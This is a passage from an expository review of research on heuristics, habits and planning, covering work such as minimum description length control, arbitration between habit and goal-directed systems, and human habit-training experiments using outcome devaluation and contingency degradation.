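Having several heuristics helps people only if they choose one that suits the task. Gigerenzer and Brighton suggest three ways people could do this. Memory limits which heuristics they can use, since someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players can bet on that player but can't compare their records. Feedback strengthens the heuristics that have worked, as in the loan experiment. People also seem to judge whether a heuristic suits the question. For example, 89% relied on recognizing a Swiss city's name to judge its population, but only 54% did so to judge its distance from Interlaken, which is almost unrelated to how well known the city is.

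These suggestions assume that the person already has a good set of heuristics. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, ask how evolution or learning could have produced one. They represent each heuristic as an ordered list of cues, with an action attached to each, and add a selector that uses cues to decide which list to apply. A toolbox's ecological rationality is then

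number of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action / number of situations

The problem is to find a toolbox of limited size that reaches some minimum score. With 40 possible events and ten actions, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ toolboxes. A clever method might skip most of them, but Rich and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. This means that unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the environment's size.

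The result holds for any minimum score above zero, and even when there are only two actions. It also holds when a good toolbox is known to exist. It holds even if the old toolbox was good and the environment changes by a single event, situation or action at a time, because a small change in the environment can require a complete rearrangement of the toolbox. Improving the toolbox step by step can therefore get stuck.

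One reply to the proof is that humans evidently did acquire good heuristics, so evolution must have been lucky. Rich and colleagues compare this to explaining 100 tails in a row by saying that a fair coin happened to fall that way. A better reply is that the proof concerns the hardest possible environments, and real ones may be easier. Rich and colleagues accept this, but want supporters of ecological rationality to say which features of real environments make the search manageable. They conclude only that the theory is incomplete. The proof doesn't favour the Bayesian side either, because similar proofs apply to exact Bayesian inference and to the evolution of a mind that uses its resources optimally.

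### Telling the two explanations apart

The effort a task takes and the accuracy of people's predictions usually change together. For example, a beginner finds a task tiring and also has few past cases to learn from. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to change either effort or accuracy and hold the other fixed.

Making information cheaper can separate the two explanations if the environment and the past cases stay the same. People who follow one cue because it predicts better should carry on, while people who do so to save effort or money should start using more cues. In Bröder's game, the share of players following one cue fell from 65% to 15%, which fits the cost explanation but doesn't test the prediction explanation fairly. Bröder had told the players how reliable each cue was, so they didn't have to estimate it from a few cases, and the bias-variance argument gave them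 little reason to ignore a free cue. A fairer test would give people free information and only a handful of past cases, so that ignoring cues predicts better.

Researchers can also give people more past cases while keeping the effort per choice the same. If people simplify to avoid variance, they should switch to separate weights at about the point where these begin to predict better. If they simplify to save effort, they should switch later, once the gain is large enough to justify the extra work, or never. The students in Binz and colleagues' alien task fit the second pattern, because they kept their simple rules while an unlimited network switched to separate weights. However, they made only ten choices per task.

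An experimenter can test whether people ignore the weaker cues or only give them little weight by making all of those cues contradict the best one. People who ignore them will still follow the best cue, while people who give them a little weight will sometimes switch.

Routine can confound any of these tests. Bröder and Newell report that people who had settled on a rule mostly kept it after the payoffs changed to favour another, even when the experimenters hinted at the change. Someone who still relies on one cue when thinking takes less effort may just be repeating what worked before, so each condition needs people who are new to the task.

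## Why would one mind have both habits and plans?

Bröder and Newell's players kept using a rule after the payoffs no longer favored it. Rats do something similar, and psychologists have used them to test when an action has become a habit. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then go to a food tray for a pellet. The experimenter makes the pellets less attractive, either by feeding the rat plenty of them or by pairing them with illness, and then lets it press the lever again without delivering any food. The pressing is a habit if the rat presses as often as before, whereas a rat that presses less is choosing the action for its outcome.

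Whether a rat acts from habit or by planning depends largely on training, according to the evidence that Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) review in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. Moderately trained rats press a lever less once the food pellets it delivers lose their appeal, but rats with long training on a single lever don't. If the rats have two actions that bring two different foods, pressing stays sensitive to the outcome even after long training. Going to the food tray, the last step before the food, also seems to stay sensitive. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, don't form the habit however long they train. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, makes even moderately trained pressing habitual. Habit and planning can evidently each work without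 the other.

Planning takes account of what the rat wants now, so it isn't obvious why a brain would let habits take over. A limit on policy complexity doesn't settle the question either, because a single compressed policy leans towards usual actions and there is no richer policy to override them. Ted Moskovitz and three colleagues at University College London and Google DeepMind have proposed that a mind does best with two policies, one that stores the routine in as simple a form as possible and another that handles the exceptions.

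### A routine plus its exceptions

The proposal rests on the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978 as a way to choose between explanations of data. The best explanation is the one that makes the whole record shortest, counting both the explanation and the corrections it needs. A timetable with 64 departures takes 64 entries, but "every 15 minutes from 6:00 to 22:00, except 13:15" fits on one line. In symbols, the principle picks the model M of the data D that minimizes

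L(M) + L(D|M)

where L is a length in bits.

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, treat an agent's own behaviour as the data. Their agent has a control policy π, which chooses the actions, and a default policy π₀, which summarizes them. The two together maximize

E[R] − λ [L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

Here E[R] is the average total reward, and λ sets how much each bit counts against reward. L(π₀) is the description length of the default policy, and L(π|π₀) is the KL divergence of the control policy from the default. The researchers call this minimum description length control.

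Suppose one goal lies to the left of a junction and another to the right, and a traveller wants the left-hand one on 90% of trips. The best default policy that ignores the goal gives "left" a probability of 90%. Turning left then diverges from the default by log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and turning right by log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. The average is 0.47 bits a trip. A default policy that took account of the goal would reduce this to zero, but it would take more bits to describe. It is worth having only if it adds fewer bits to the description than it removes from the divergence.

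The 0.47 bits are also the policy complexity of always turning the correct way. If the default policy could not depend on the situation, its best form would be the marginal action distribution, and the divergence penalty would be the usual penalty on policy complexity. Moskovitz and colleagues let the default policy depend on the situation, with a penalty for doing so. It can then hold routines for particular places or cues, provided they are simple.

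### Two identical networks, one of them noisy

In the simulations, each policy is a recurrent neural network. The two networks have the same size and structure, and both receive the agent's current observation, last action and last reward. The control network learns by trial and error to earn reward, with a penalty for diverging from the default policy. Its output always determines the action. The default network learns to predict the control network's action probabilities.

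Noise keeps the default network simple. The simulation multiplies each of the network's connection strengths by a random factor, and training favours large random variation. A connection whose strength varies a lot carries little information. Its strength becomes precise only if that improves the prediction by more than the training penalty for precision, so noise obscures inputs that seldom help. Binz and colleagues used the same technique to keep their network's description short.

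The researchers built in some of the difference between the networks, since only one has noise and only one learns to copy, but they did not decide which inputs each would use. Designers of earlier agents with two learned policies usually hid some input, most often the goal, from the default policy. Here the default network receives the goal and learns whether to use it.

The formula has a single λ, but the simulations weight each penalty separately. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the settings. Each nat of divergence usually subtracts 0.1 points, or about 0.07 points per bit, and the weight on the default network's complexity is usually 1. These weights are called α and β. Both multiply a penalty, so this β works like 1/β in the compression formula.

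### Finding the way and naming colours

In one simulation, the agent moved around a grid of four rooms, and a cue indicated the goal's location. The goal was in the top left corner in 90% of episodes and in the bottom right corner in the others. After 30,000 episodes, the agent could reach either goal from anywhere, but the default network had learned to ignore the cue. When the researchers removed the control network and let the default network choose actions, the agent always went to the frequent goal.

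Damage to the prefrontal cortex can have a similar effect on people. In a 2008 case study by Elisa Ciaramelli, when a patient failed to reach an assigned destination, they often went to a familiar place instead. Frequent reminders of the goal helped, but an uninformative warning did not. Moskovitz and colleagues don't claim that either network corresponds to a particular region of the brain.

The Stroop task tests the same conflict between practice and instruction. People see the name of a colour printed in coloured ink, and must either read the word or name the ink colour. They are slow to say "blue" when the word RED is printed in blue, because reading is much better practised. The simulated version had two words and two ink colours, and reading was the task on 80% of trials.

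The default network learned to go by the word and ignore the ink and the instruction. Given how often each kind of trial occurred, the word alone gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the ink and 50% for the instruction. Naming the ink when it conflicts with the word therefore means diverging from the default policy by about 3.3 bits, compared with about 0.15 bits on every other kind of trial. At 0.07 points per bit, the penalty for diverging by 3.3 bits is 0.23 points, but the right answer earns a full point, so the control policy overrides the default.

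The researchers measured response time by showing each stimulus until the control policy was sufficiently certain, up to five times, and counting the showings. Colour-naming trials in which the ink conflicted with the word took longest, as they do for people. The researchers did not report removing the control network here, but doing so would leave the default network, whose answers follow the word even when the task is to name the ink.

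They did test an agent with only a control network and no default network. Both it and the intact agent practised naming colours without words and reading words without colours until they made no mistakes. They then saw coloured words for the first time. When the word and the ink colour conflicted, the intact agent named the ink correctly on the vast majority of trials, significantly more often than the agent without a default network. The intact agent still showed the Stroop effect, as people do when they first meet the task.

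Practice can also reverse the effect. In 1988, Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar taught people to call certain shapes by colour names. At first a shape's colour interfered with naming the shape, but after long training the shape's name interfered with naming its colour. The simulation reproduced this reversal.

### Avoiding the harder task

People who can choose between two versions of the Stroop task tend to choose the one with fewer conflicts. The simulated agent did the same. It chose between a set in which 90% of colour-naming trials had a conflict and a set in which 10% did, and it preferred the second, although a right answer earned the same in both.

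Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this preference to the divergence penalty. With the figures above, the penalty averages 0.21 points a trial in the harder set and 0.03 in the easier one. However, a learner that still makes mistakes on conflict trials will also earn less in the harder set, which could produce the same preference. In the 2023 version's learning rule, only later rewards affect how the agent values a choice. The penalty acts separately at each step, so the rule doesn't pass the later penalty back to the choice of set. This makes it hard to rule out mistakes as the explanation.

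The theory also doesn't yet justify the penalty. An agent could put reward first and compress its behaviour only as far as possible without losing any. It would then have no reason to avoid a harder task that offered the same reward. The researchers acknowledge that demand avoidance depends on trading reward against compression, and leave open whether this trade can be justified.

### The two-step task

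Psychologists use the two-step task to distinguish planning from simply repeating choices that were rewarded. The player presses one of two buttons. The left button leads to room A 80% of the time and otherwise to room B, and the right button does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these odds swap from time to time.

Suppose the player presses the left button, lands in room B by chance, and wins. A player who plans should now press the right button, because room B just produced a win and the right button usually leads there. Researchers call this strategy model-based because it uses a model of what leads where. A player using a model-free strategy strengthens whichever action came before a reward, and so will press the left button again. The two strategies also differ after a loss in a room the button seldom leads to, since the planner then has reason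 to press the same button again.

When the buttons always lead to the same rooms, a player can imitate planning with a fixed rule that picks a button based on which room last gave a reward. The simulated task prevented this by sometimes swapping the buttons' destinations and using a signal to show the current arrangement. Using the signal makes the policy more complex, because the right button depends on both the signal and which room is giving rewards.

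With one group of settings, the control network learned the model-based pattern and the default network learned the model-free one. Removing the control network shifted behaviour away from planning, and disrupting the prefrontal cortex has a similar effect in people.

The result depends heavily on those settings. The researchers tried 54 combinations of the two weights and the size of the rewards. The clean division appeared when the weight on complexity was 100, while most of their other simulations used 1. Over large parts of the range, both networks showed a mixture of the two patterns, and a mainly model-based, model-free or repetitive pattern could appear in either network.

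People often show a mixture too, which Moskovitz and colleagues count in the theory's favour. But if the theory allows any of these patterns in either network, none of them is strong evidence for it. Under the theory, the mind should also minimize the total description length of behaviour. By the measure in the 2023 version, that length is lowest when the weight is 1, but the clean division occurs at a weight of 100.

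### Pressing on after the reward has gone

In another kind of habit experiment, an animal that used to get food by pressing a lever now gets it whether or not it presses. Animals usually press less, but they change more slowly if they were trained for a long time beforehand.

The simulated agent chose between a lever that gave 1 point half the time and "leisure", which always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever stopped giving points. In one version, leisure then also gave the rewards the lever no longer did. The agent had 750 trials to adjust, and the longer it had trained before the change, the more it still pressed the lever at the end.

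After short training, the default network had not yet copied the lever pressing, so the control network could change its behaviour with little penalty. After long training, the default policy strongly favoured the lever, so every other choice incurred a divergence penalty. Removing the default network weakened this effect of long training, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum keeps overtrained rats more flexible.

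The default network also made the agent repeat its choices. In a game with two options whose chances of reward drifted from trial to trial, rats tend to repeat their recent choices whether or not those choices were rewarded. The two-network agent did the same, but an agent without a default network did not.

These results cover one mark of a habit, that the action continues after it stops bringing the reward. The other mark is that the action continues after the animal stops wanting the reward, as with the overfed rats. The researchers did not simulate this in these tests, but the same mechanism should produce it, since a strong default policy would also slow the response to a change in the food's value.

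### Deciding by one reason

The last group of simulations used Binz and colleagues' alien-comparison task, in the version where the order of the features' importance is known. With the usual penalties, the agent based its decisions on the most important feature alone, as most of the students did. When the researchers reduced the penalty for divergence between the control and default policies from 0.1 to 0.01, the control network began to weigh several features, but the default network still used only one. The two policies diverged most when the agent's decision departed from the heuristic.

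Unlike the single network of Binz and colleagues, this model has a simple rule and a fuller calculation side by side. Moskovitz and colleagues connect this arrangement with brain scans in which areas that detect conflict become active when a person resists a tempting heuristic answer. They also connect the lower penalty with Newell and Shanks's finding that people looked beyond one cue when information was cheap relative to the prize. This second link is loose, because Newell and Shanks charged people for uncovering a cue, while the simulation penalizes departures from a routine and both networks receive every feature without penalty.

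In almost all the comparisons with people and animals, the researchers trained the networks to do the tasks, not to match anyone's data, and then checked whether known patterns appeared. They did not fit response times or choice probabilities, or compare the fit with that of other models. Earlier models had already reproduced most of these patterns. The advance is that one objective covers cognitive control, learning from reward and heuristic choice, which previous models had treated separately.

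### Why a simple routine helps with new tasks

Moskovitz and colleagues argue for compressing behaviour because it speeds up the learning of related tasks. Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Minimum Description Length Control* with agents that practised reaching goals in two of the four rooms and then had to find goals in the other two. The compressed default network ignored the goal and relied on the agent's position and the direction it had just moved in. This typically took the agent to the nearest door, which is useful whatever the goal.

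Agents with an uncompressed default network adapted more slowly than those with a compressed one, because the uncompressed network had copied routes to the old goals. Agents whose designers had hidden the goal from the default network did about as well as the compressed ones. So the advantage here comes from keeping the goal out of the default network, which compression did without designers having to specify it.

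The result was similar for simulated bodies. A two-legged walker learned to run faster if it had already learned to stand and walk. Agents that had just learned to balance an upright pole never managed to swing a hanging pole upright with an uncompressed default network, which had copied the balancing.

Moskovitz and colleagues also proved that the default policy's average shortfall against the best one in hindsight shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of tasks so far. The proof rests on some assumptions, including that the tasks are drawn independently from the same source. A routine can therefore hurt when the next task is unlike the earlier ones, as when the lever stops giving a reward. They accept this, and claim only that compression helps on average.

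This reason for having habits doesn't depend on a scarce resource. Even a mind with unlimited capacity could gain by storing a simple routine, much as Ben gained by ignoring gardens. The researchers likewise describe limits on complexity as useful for learning rather than fixed by the nature of the brain. In their model, a habit saves bits of divergence between the control policy and the default. It doesn't save thinking at the moment of action, because the control network computes its own policy even when it agrees with the default. If habits exist to save people the work of thinking, the model would also need a way to switch the control network off.

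### Choosing the more reliable controller

Daw and colleagues addressed when control should pass between planning and habit. They suppose that planning searches a tree of possible futures, while habit relies on a cached value, a single stored number for how much reward an action has tended to bring. The cached value doesn't record which food the action brought, so it doesn't change when a rat loses its appetite for that food.

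Neither controller is perfectly accurate. A single experience improves the tree search's estimates for every action that leads to the same place, while new information about the food takes several more trials to change the lever's cached value. But searching takes computation, and each step adds some error. The brain tracks how uncertain each controller is and uses the value from the more certain one.

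Suppose that after long training the variance of the search's estimate is 0.005 plus 0.01 for each step ahead, and the variance of the cached value is 0.02. For the food tray, one step from the reward, the search has the lower variance (0.015). For the lever, two steps away, the cached value does (0.02 against 0.025). With two levers and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, which raises both variances. The cached value's might rise more, to 0.035 against 0.03 for the search, so the rat goes on planning. These are the three cases in the rat experiments. Daw and colleagues reproduced the pattern in simulations with a full version of the model, though they too aimed for a qualitative match.

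The account explains why behavior at the food tray and in the two-lever task resists becoming habitual, which minimum description length control has not been shown to explain. But it treats computation only as a source of error. Under this theory, a person whose calculations were accurate but tiring would always plan, so it doesn't explain why people avoid effort.

### Weighing the cost of planning

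Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman proposed that people compare the extra reward that planning would bring with the effort it would take. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) showed that planning brings no more reward in the standard two-step task than the less effortful strategy does, so the task is badly suited to testing this theory.

They therefore designed a version with two starting screens whose buttons lead to the same places. A planner who learns something after one screen can use it on the other, whereas a model-free learner has to learn it twice. Planning earns more reward in this version, and people planned more than in the original task. In the follow-up, *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), higher stakes made people plan more in this version but made no difference in the one where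 both strategies earn the same.

Minimum description length control predicts this effect of the stakes, which uncertainty alone does not. Larger rewards can outweigh a divergence penalty that stays the same, though they give people no reason to diverge if diverging earns nothing extra. The two theories penalize different things. If planning itself takes effort, people should avoid a problem that needs a long calculation even when the answer turns out to be their usual action. A divergence penalty gives them no reason to avoid it, because they end up doing what they would have done by routine.

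### Habits without rewards

Daw's and Kool's theories assume that a habit is a stored record of past reward. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig dispute this in *Habits without values* (2019). In their model, taking an action in a situation strengthens the tendency to take it there again, whether or not it was rewarded. Reward affects habits only indirectly, because the goal-directed system often chooses rewarding actions and the habit system learns to repeat them.

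In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated choice between two actions. Action A gives a reward half the time and action B never does, until they swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is better, but the habit system keeps favouring A until the agent has chosen B consistently for some time. The agent combines both systems, and the goal-directed system has less influence as habits strengthen.

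Some researchers separate habits from model-free learning for two reasons. Psychologists have long described habits as the product of repetition. Brain studies also find that model-free and model-based learning involve largely the same regions, mostly those needed for goal-directed behaviour, whereas habits depend on different ones. Some human data also support the separation. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* reports that people favoured actions they had chosen often, regardless of reward, though reward had the larger effect.

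Moskovitz and colleagues, including Miller, describe a default network that also learns without reward. But it copies the control policy's probabilities instead of the actions taken, and it has a limit on complexity.

### One policy that repeats itself

Gershman argued in 2020 that repetition does not require a second control system, because policy compression already produces it. In the policy compression formula, the effect of an action's reward is multiplied by how often that action is chosen across all situations. Bhui and colleagues explain that a learner who estimates these frequencies from past choices will tend to repeat those choices, which can be sensible where situations change slowly.

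Suppose someone has chosen the left option 80% of the time, and the right option now pays one point more. At exp(β) = 4, the odds of choosing right over left are 0.2 × 4 to 0.8, so the person chooses each option half the time. Without that history, they would choose right 80% of the time. As they choose right more often, its past frequency rises and the bias toward left fades.

This is the simplest explanation of repetition, but it covers less. The marginal action distribution is the same in every situation, so it can't represent a habit specific to one junction or one lever. On this account, a driver who turns left at one junction and right at most others would be biased towards turning right everywhere. To explain why a driver turns towards the office on a day off, the theory needs either a situation-specific default or a policy that ignores what day it is.

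| Account | What the routine part stores | When the plan prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum description length control | A simple summary of the control policy | When departing from the routine earns more than the divergence penalty |
| Arbitration by uncertainty | The reward each action has tended to bring | When the plan's estimate is more certain |
| Arbitration by cost and benefit | The reward each action has tended to bring | When planning earns more than its effort costs |
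| Habits without values | How often the person took each action in that situation | When the habit is weak or reward clearly favours another action |
| Policy compression | How often the person takes each action overall | When information is cheap relative to reward |

An experiment could distinguish between several of these accounts by having people practise two routines equally often and for equal reward. In one, the right key would depend on a single cue, such as the colour of a shape. In the other, it would depend on the combination of colour and shape, with one key for red circles and blue squares and another for blue circles and red squares. Miller's model strengthens each response to each picture separately, so both routines should become equally habitual. A default network with a limit on complexity should learn the single-cue routine sooner. Policy compression gives no reason to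 expect a difference, because the two routines have the same policy complexity and use the keys equally often.

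## Do human habits behave as the theory says?

Minimum description length control, the repetition model of Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, and policy compression all predict that people will find it hard to drop an action they have repeated often. In the first two, a routine grows with practice, so three days of practice should leave a stronger routine than one, unless the routine has already reached full strength. In policy compression, only each action's share of everything the person does matters. Someone who presses two keys equally often on Monday and still does so on Wednesday has the same shares, so the extra practice should change nothing.

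### Two tests for a habit

The experiments with overfed rats use a test called outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed. The rats get no food during the test so that they can't learn anything new about the lever.

Contingency degradation leaves the reward alone and changes what the action does. Researchers measure the link between the two as

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

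If food follows 60% of presses and never comes without one, ΔP is 0.6. If food then also arrives 90% of the time when the animal doesn't press, ΔP falls to 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and each press lowers the chance of food. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) write in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that how well animals adapt to such a change seems to depend on how long they have trained, though not all the evidence agrees. They also note that rats with damage to hippocampal structures fail to adjust to the changed link between pressing and food but still respond to devaluation, so the two tests don't measure quite the same ability.

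Neither test can distinguish a strong habit from poor planning, because either could make an animal or person keep responding. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, point out that varying the length of practice helps, since more practice should strengthen a habit without impairing the ability to plan.

### Five attempts to train a habit

When de Wit and colleagues began their work, only one experiment had shown that long practice makes people's actions habitual. In that 2009 experiment, Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues had 31 people in a brain scanner press keys for two snacks. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. Afterwards, people who had practised for one day pressed less for that snack, while people who had practised for three days kept pressing for it.

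De Wit and colleagues looked for the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016. They chose groups large enough to have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of Tricomi's. The Bayes factor in the last column of the table here measures how much better the data fit the idea that practice doesn't affect flexibility than the idea that it does. A value below 1 means the data fit an effect better.

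| What people worked for | People | Practice compared | How the outcome lost its value | Evidence for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Experimenter disconnected one electrode | 1.8 |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Experimenter removed one earpiece | 0.7 |
| Pictures of coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Some coins began to lose points | 4.0 |
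| Snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate their fill of one snack | 4.0 |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | People ate their fill of one snack | 3.7 |

In every experiment, people cut their responses for the devalued outcome more than for the other one. With the shocks, for example, they responded 74% less to the cue for the disconnected wrist and 2% less to the cue for the other wrist. Extra practice didn't reliably change this. The only hint of an effect came from the noise experiment, where people with 48 trials per cue differed from those with 4, but people with 96 trials did not.

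The shock and noise results are close to uninformative, since their Bayes factors are near 1. The other three provide moderate evidence that practice made no difference. The two snack experiments copied Tricomi's procedure, except that people sat at an ordinary desk and the experimenters reminded them every day that they didn't have to press for snacks they didn't want. De Wit and colleagues suggested that the noise and stress of a scanner might have helped habits form in the original. But Eva Pool and colleagues later found no effect of practice in a large replication at several laboratories, and Rani Gera and colleagues found none in a replication that used a scanner.

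In the Amsterdam experiment, people who had practised for three days agreed more strongly than the other group that they had pressed without having to remember to, but they were no less able to stop. In a fast follow-up test, each snack's cue appeared 27 times, for 0.8 seconds each time. Both groups pressed about 22 times for the snack they wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit, with a range of 18 to 254. But Molinero and colleagues cite work in which extending practice from a few days to several weeks did not greatly strengthen the habits people showed.

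### Changing the link instead of the reward

Molinero and colleagues preregistered three experiments using contingency degradation, which researchers had seldom tried on people after long practice. Students pressed a key when a shape appeared, and each second with a press had a 60% chance of earning coins. Over three days, they practiced with one shape for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for only 6. Then, without warning, each second without a press began to have a 90% chance of earning coins, so not pressing became the better choice.

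In the first experiment, the share of seconds in which 50 students pressed fell from 90% to 38% for the much-practised shape, and from 88% to 36% for the other. An analysis of the first test block alone suggested that the much-practised shape was harder to resist, but Molinero and colleagues repeated the experiment with 147 students and did not find this effect. They also found no effect in an experiment with 57 students who had taken no earlier test that might have put them on their guard. The Bayes factors for the comparisons between the two shapes were between 2.6 and 8.3 in favour of no difference.

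Some students kept pressing, but they tended to be the ones who still believed, mistakenly, that pressing brought coins. Their behaviour would count as a habit on the test, although they were pressing to get the coins.

These results also bear on policy compression, which could easily explain the coin-picture experiment. In that experiment, people used the left and right keys equally often for the much-practised and little-practised cues, so overall frequency gave no reason for a difference. In Molinero's experiments, each shape had its own key, and people pressed the key for the much-practised shape far more often. Policy compression would predict some extra bias towards that key.

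The null results may be due to the test, which asked people to hold back a response. Molinero and colleagues cite Yue Du and Adrian Haith, who found that the choice between responding and not responding stays easy to control. Habits may interfere more when a person has to replace one response with another.

### When the reward hasn't really lost its value

Pool, Gera and their colleagues drew a different conclusion from their failed replications. Most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack, whether they had practiced for one day or three. The researchers proposed that the task creates habits so quickly that further practice has no additional effect.

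Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Someone who has eaten too many crisps may still want to win more, whether to eat later, to do well in the experiment or to pass the time. So the researchers replaced the snacks with money. 107 students pressed keys to collect gold bars and diamonds, both of which added to their pay. After one or three days of practice, the students learned that one of the two would now reduce their pay.

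Practice again had no reliable effect on how much people cut their presses for the outcome that now lost them money. A statistical procedure sorted the 107 people by how much they had adjusted. It put 71 in the more flexible group, and most of the others had adjusted somewhat too. The flexible group included 77% of the people with three days of practice and 56% of those with one day. If a single day had already produced full-strength habits, most people in both practice groups should have kept pressing.

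People who rated the devalued outcome as less unpleasant also adjusted their behavior less (a correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same relationship in Pool's data (0.20) and Gera's (0.28), where people rated snacks. These correlations are modest, and the researchers hadn't planned the analyses in advance. They suggest that some of the apparent habits, though not necessarily all, were choices by people who still wanted the snack.

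Using money instead of snacks changes the stakes as well as the clarity of the instructions. Pressing for an unwanted crisp has almost no consequence, while pressing for the wrong gold bar loses money. An agent penalized for departing from its routine would keep pressing in the first case and stop in the second, so the contrast between the snack and money experiments doesn't rule out a default policy. The lack of any increase in habitual responding with practice is harder to explain with minimum description length control.

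### Habits that appear when people hurry

A strong default policy can have little visible effect when people have time to think. Suppose someone's default gives an old key a probability of 90% and a new key 10%, and the new key now earns one point more. Under the compression formula with this fixed default, the odds of pressing the new key are exp(β)/9. With plenty of time, exp(β) might be 90, and the person would press the new key 91% of the time. Someone whose default treats the keys equally would press it 99% of the time, and a small experiment could miss that difference. If hurrying reduces exp(β) to 3, the first person presses the new key only 25% of the time and the second 75%. In Ortega and Stocker's puzzle experiment, β rose with the time allowed, which gives some reason to expect such a drop.

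Experiments with deadlines do find that people make old responses by mistake. Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise a set of responses at length and then switch to a partly different set. Molinero and colleagues report that the participants made the old responses by mistake when they had between 300 and 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. David Luque and colleagues compared short practice with three days of practice. When people had at most half a second, switching away from a response harmed their performance more after the longer practice. With four seconds, the difference disappeared.

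The length of practice can matter, but its effect is narrow. Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, observe that long practice of one response makes people slower to produce a new one, but rarely makes outright slips more common. In their own experiments, vans and scooters carried ice creams past the player, who had 0.6 seconds to press a key for the valuable ones and hold back for the others. When some ice creams changed value, people did worse on those than on ice creams that kept their value. This happened both when people had to stop pressing and when they had to start, so a general tendency to press can't explain it. Practising with some vehicles three times as often made the responses feel more automatic but didn't make people less flexible.

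Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, tested how a routine combines with reward. Sixty people played an online game over two days. Targets appeared in four places, each with its own key, and the player had 0.6 seconds to press the right one. In half the blocks of trials, the targets followed a repeating sequence of 12 places, which the researchers never mentioned. On 15% of trials, two targets appeared and the player could choose either. One earned a point 80% of the time and the other 20%, and players knew which places were better.

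Players responded about 10 milliseconds faster in the blocks with a sequence, so they had picked up something of the pattern. When two targets appeared, they chose the better one most often if it was also next in the sequence and least often if the sequence led to the other. Wagner and colleagues described these choices with a simple rule:

log odds of the better key = θ_Q · ΔQ + θ_R · ΔR

ΔQ is the difference in learned reward between the two keys. ΔR is the difference in how often the player had pressed each key after the same two previous presses. The researchers estimated the weights θ from the choices. Models with the repetition term fitted clearly better than models with reward alone, even though Wagner and colleagues had given the reward-only models the type of each trial.

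The rule has the same form as policy compression, but the default in policy compression is how often each key is pressed overall, which can't favour a key only when it is next in the sequence. A default that depends on the situation fits the choices better.

R is a share, like the frequencies in policy compression. Once a player almost always presses the same key after a certain pair of presses, R is close to 1 and more repetition hardly raises it. This kind of pull could build up within a session and then level off, which would fit the finding that these effects appear quickly and don't strengthen over extra days.

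However, on trials with one target, the sequence did predict where the target would appear, so anticipating the next place helped players respond in time. A player who had learned to expect a target there would make the same choices as one with a habit of pressing that key.

About half of the players seemed to reduce the influence of the routine when it conflicted with reward, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the routine itself. Response times suggest how they did so. When the sequence pointed to the better key, players leaned towards it before the targets appeared. When it pointed to the worse key, they took longer to choose. Minimum description length control would predict this delay, since the control policy has to depart from its default.

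### Planners with the wrong map

The two-step task provided much of the earlier evidence that people mix planning with a simpler strategy of repeating whatever was rewarded. The simulated agents of Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced that mixture, but this is weaker support for the theory if the mixture in people has a different cause.

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that apparent model-free learning often comes from misunderstanding the task. They recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that they had set out to study habits but found results that neither model-free learning nor planning could explain. Suspecting that people were confused, they replaced the usual abstract instructions with a story that explained the events in the game. People who heard the story behaved almost like pure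 planners and showed almost no sign of model-free learning.

A player who plans but misunderstands the task can look like one acting out of habit. In the version described earlier, the left button leads to room A 80% of the time. Suppose a player presses it, lands in room B by chance and wins, then wrongly concludes that the buttons have swapped and that the left one now leads to room B. It then makes sense to press the left button again. If the player had lost in room B, the same belief would lead them to press the right button instead. Both choices match the model-free pattern, although the player planned each one. Someone who makes this mistake only some of the time will look like they are using a mixture of planning and habit.

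Habit can also be mistaken for planning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) showed in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* that, under certain designs, a learner that does no planning produces the pattern researchers usually credit to planning. Whether a person is classified as planning or acting from habit therefore depends partly on details of the task that look harmless.

The task also measures something other than habit in the older sense. De Wit and colleagues review studies that gave the same people a two-step task and a devaluation test. People who planned more in the two-step task adjusted better in the devaluation test, but their reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to their performance in that test. If model-free learning were the source of habits, people who relied on it more should have persisted more after devaluation.

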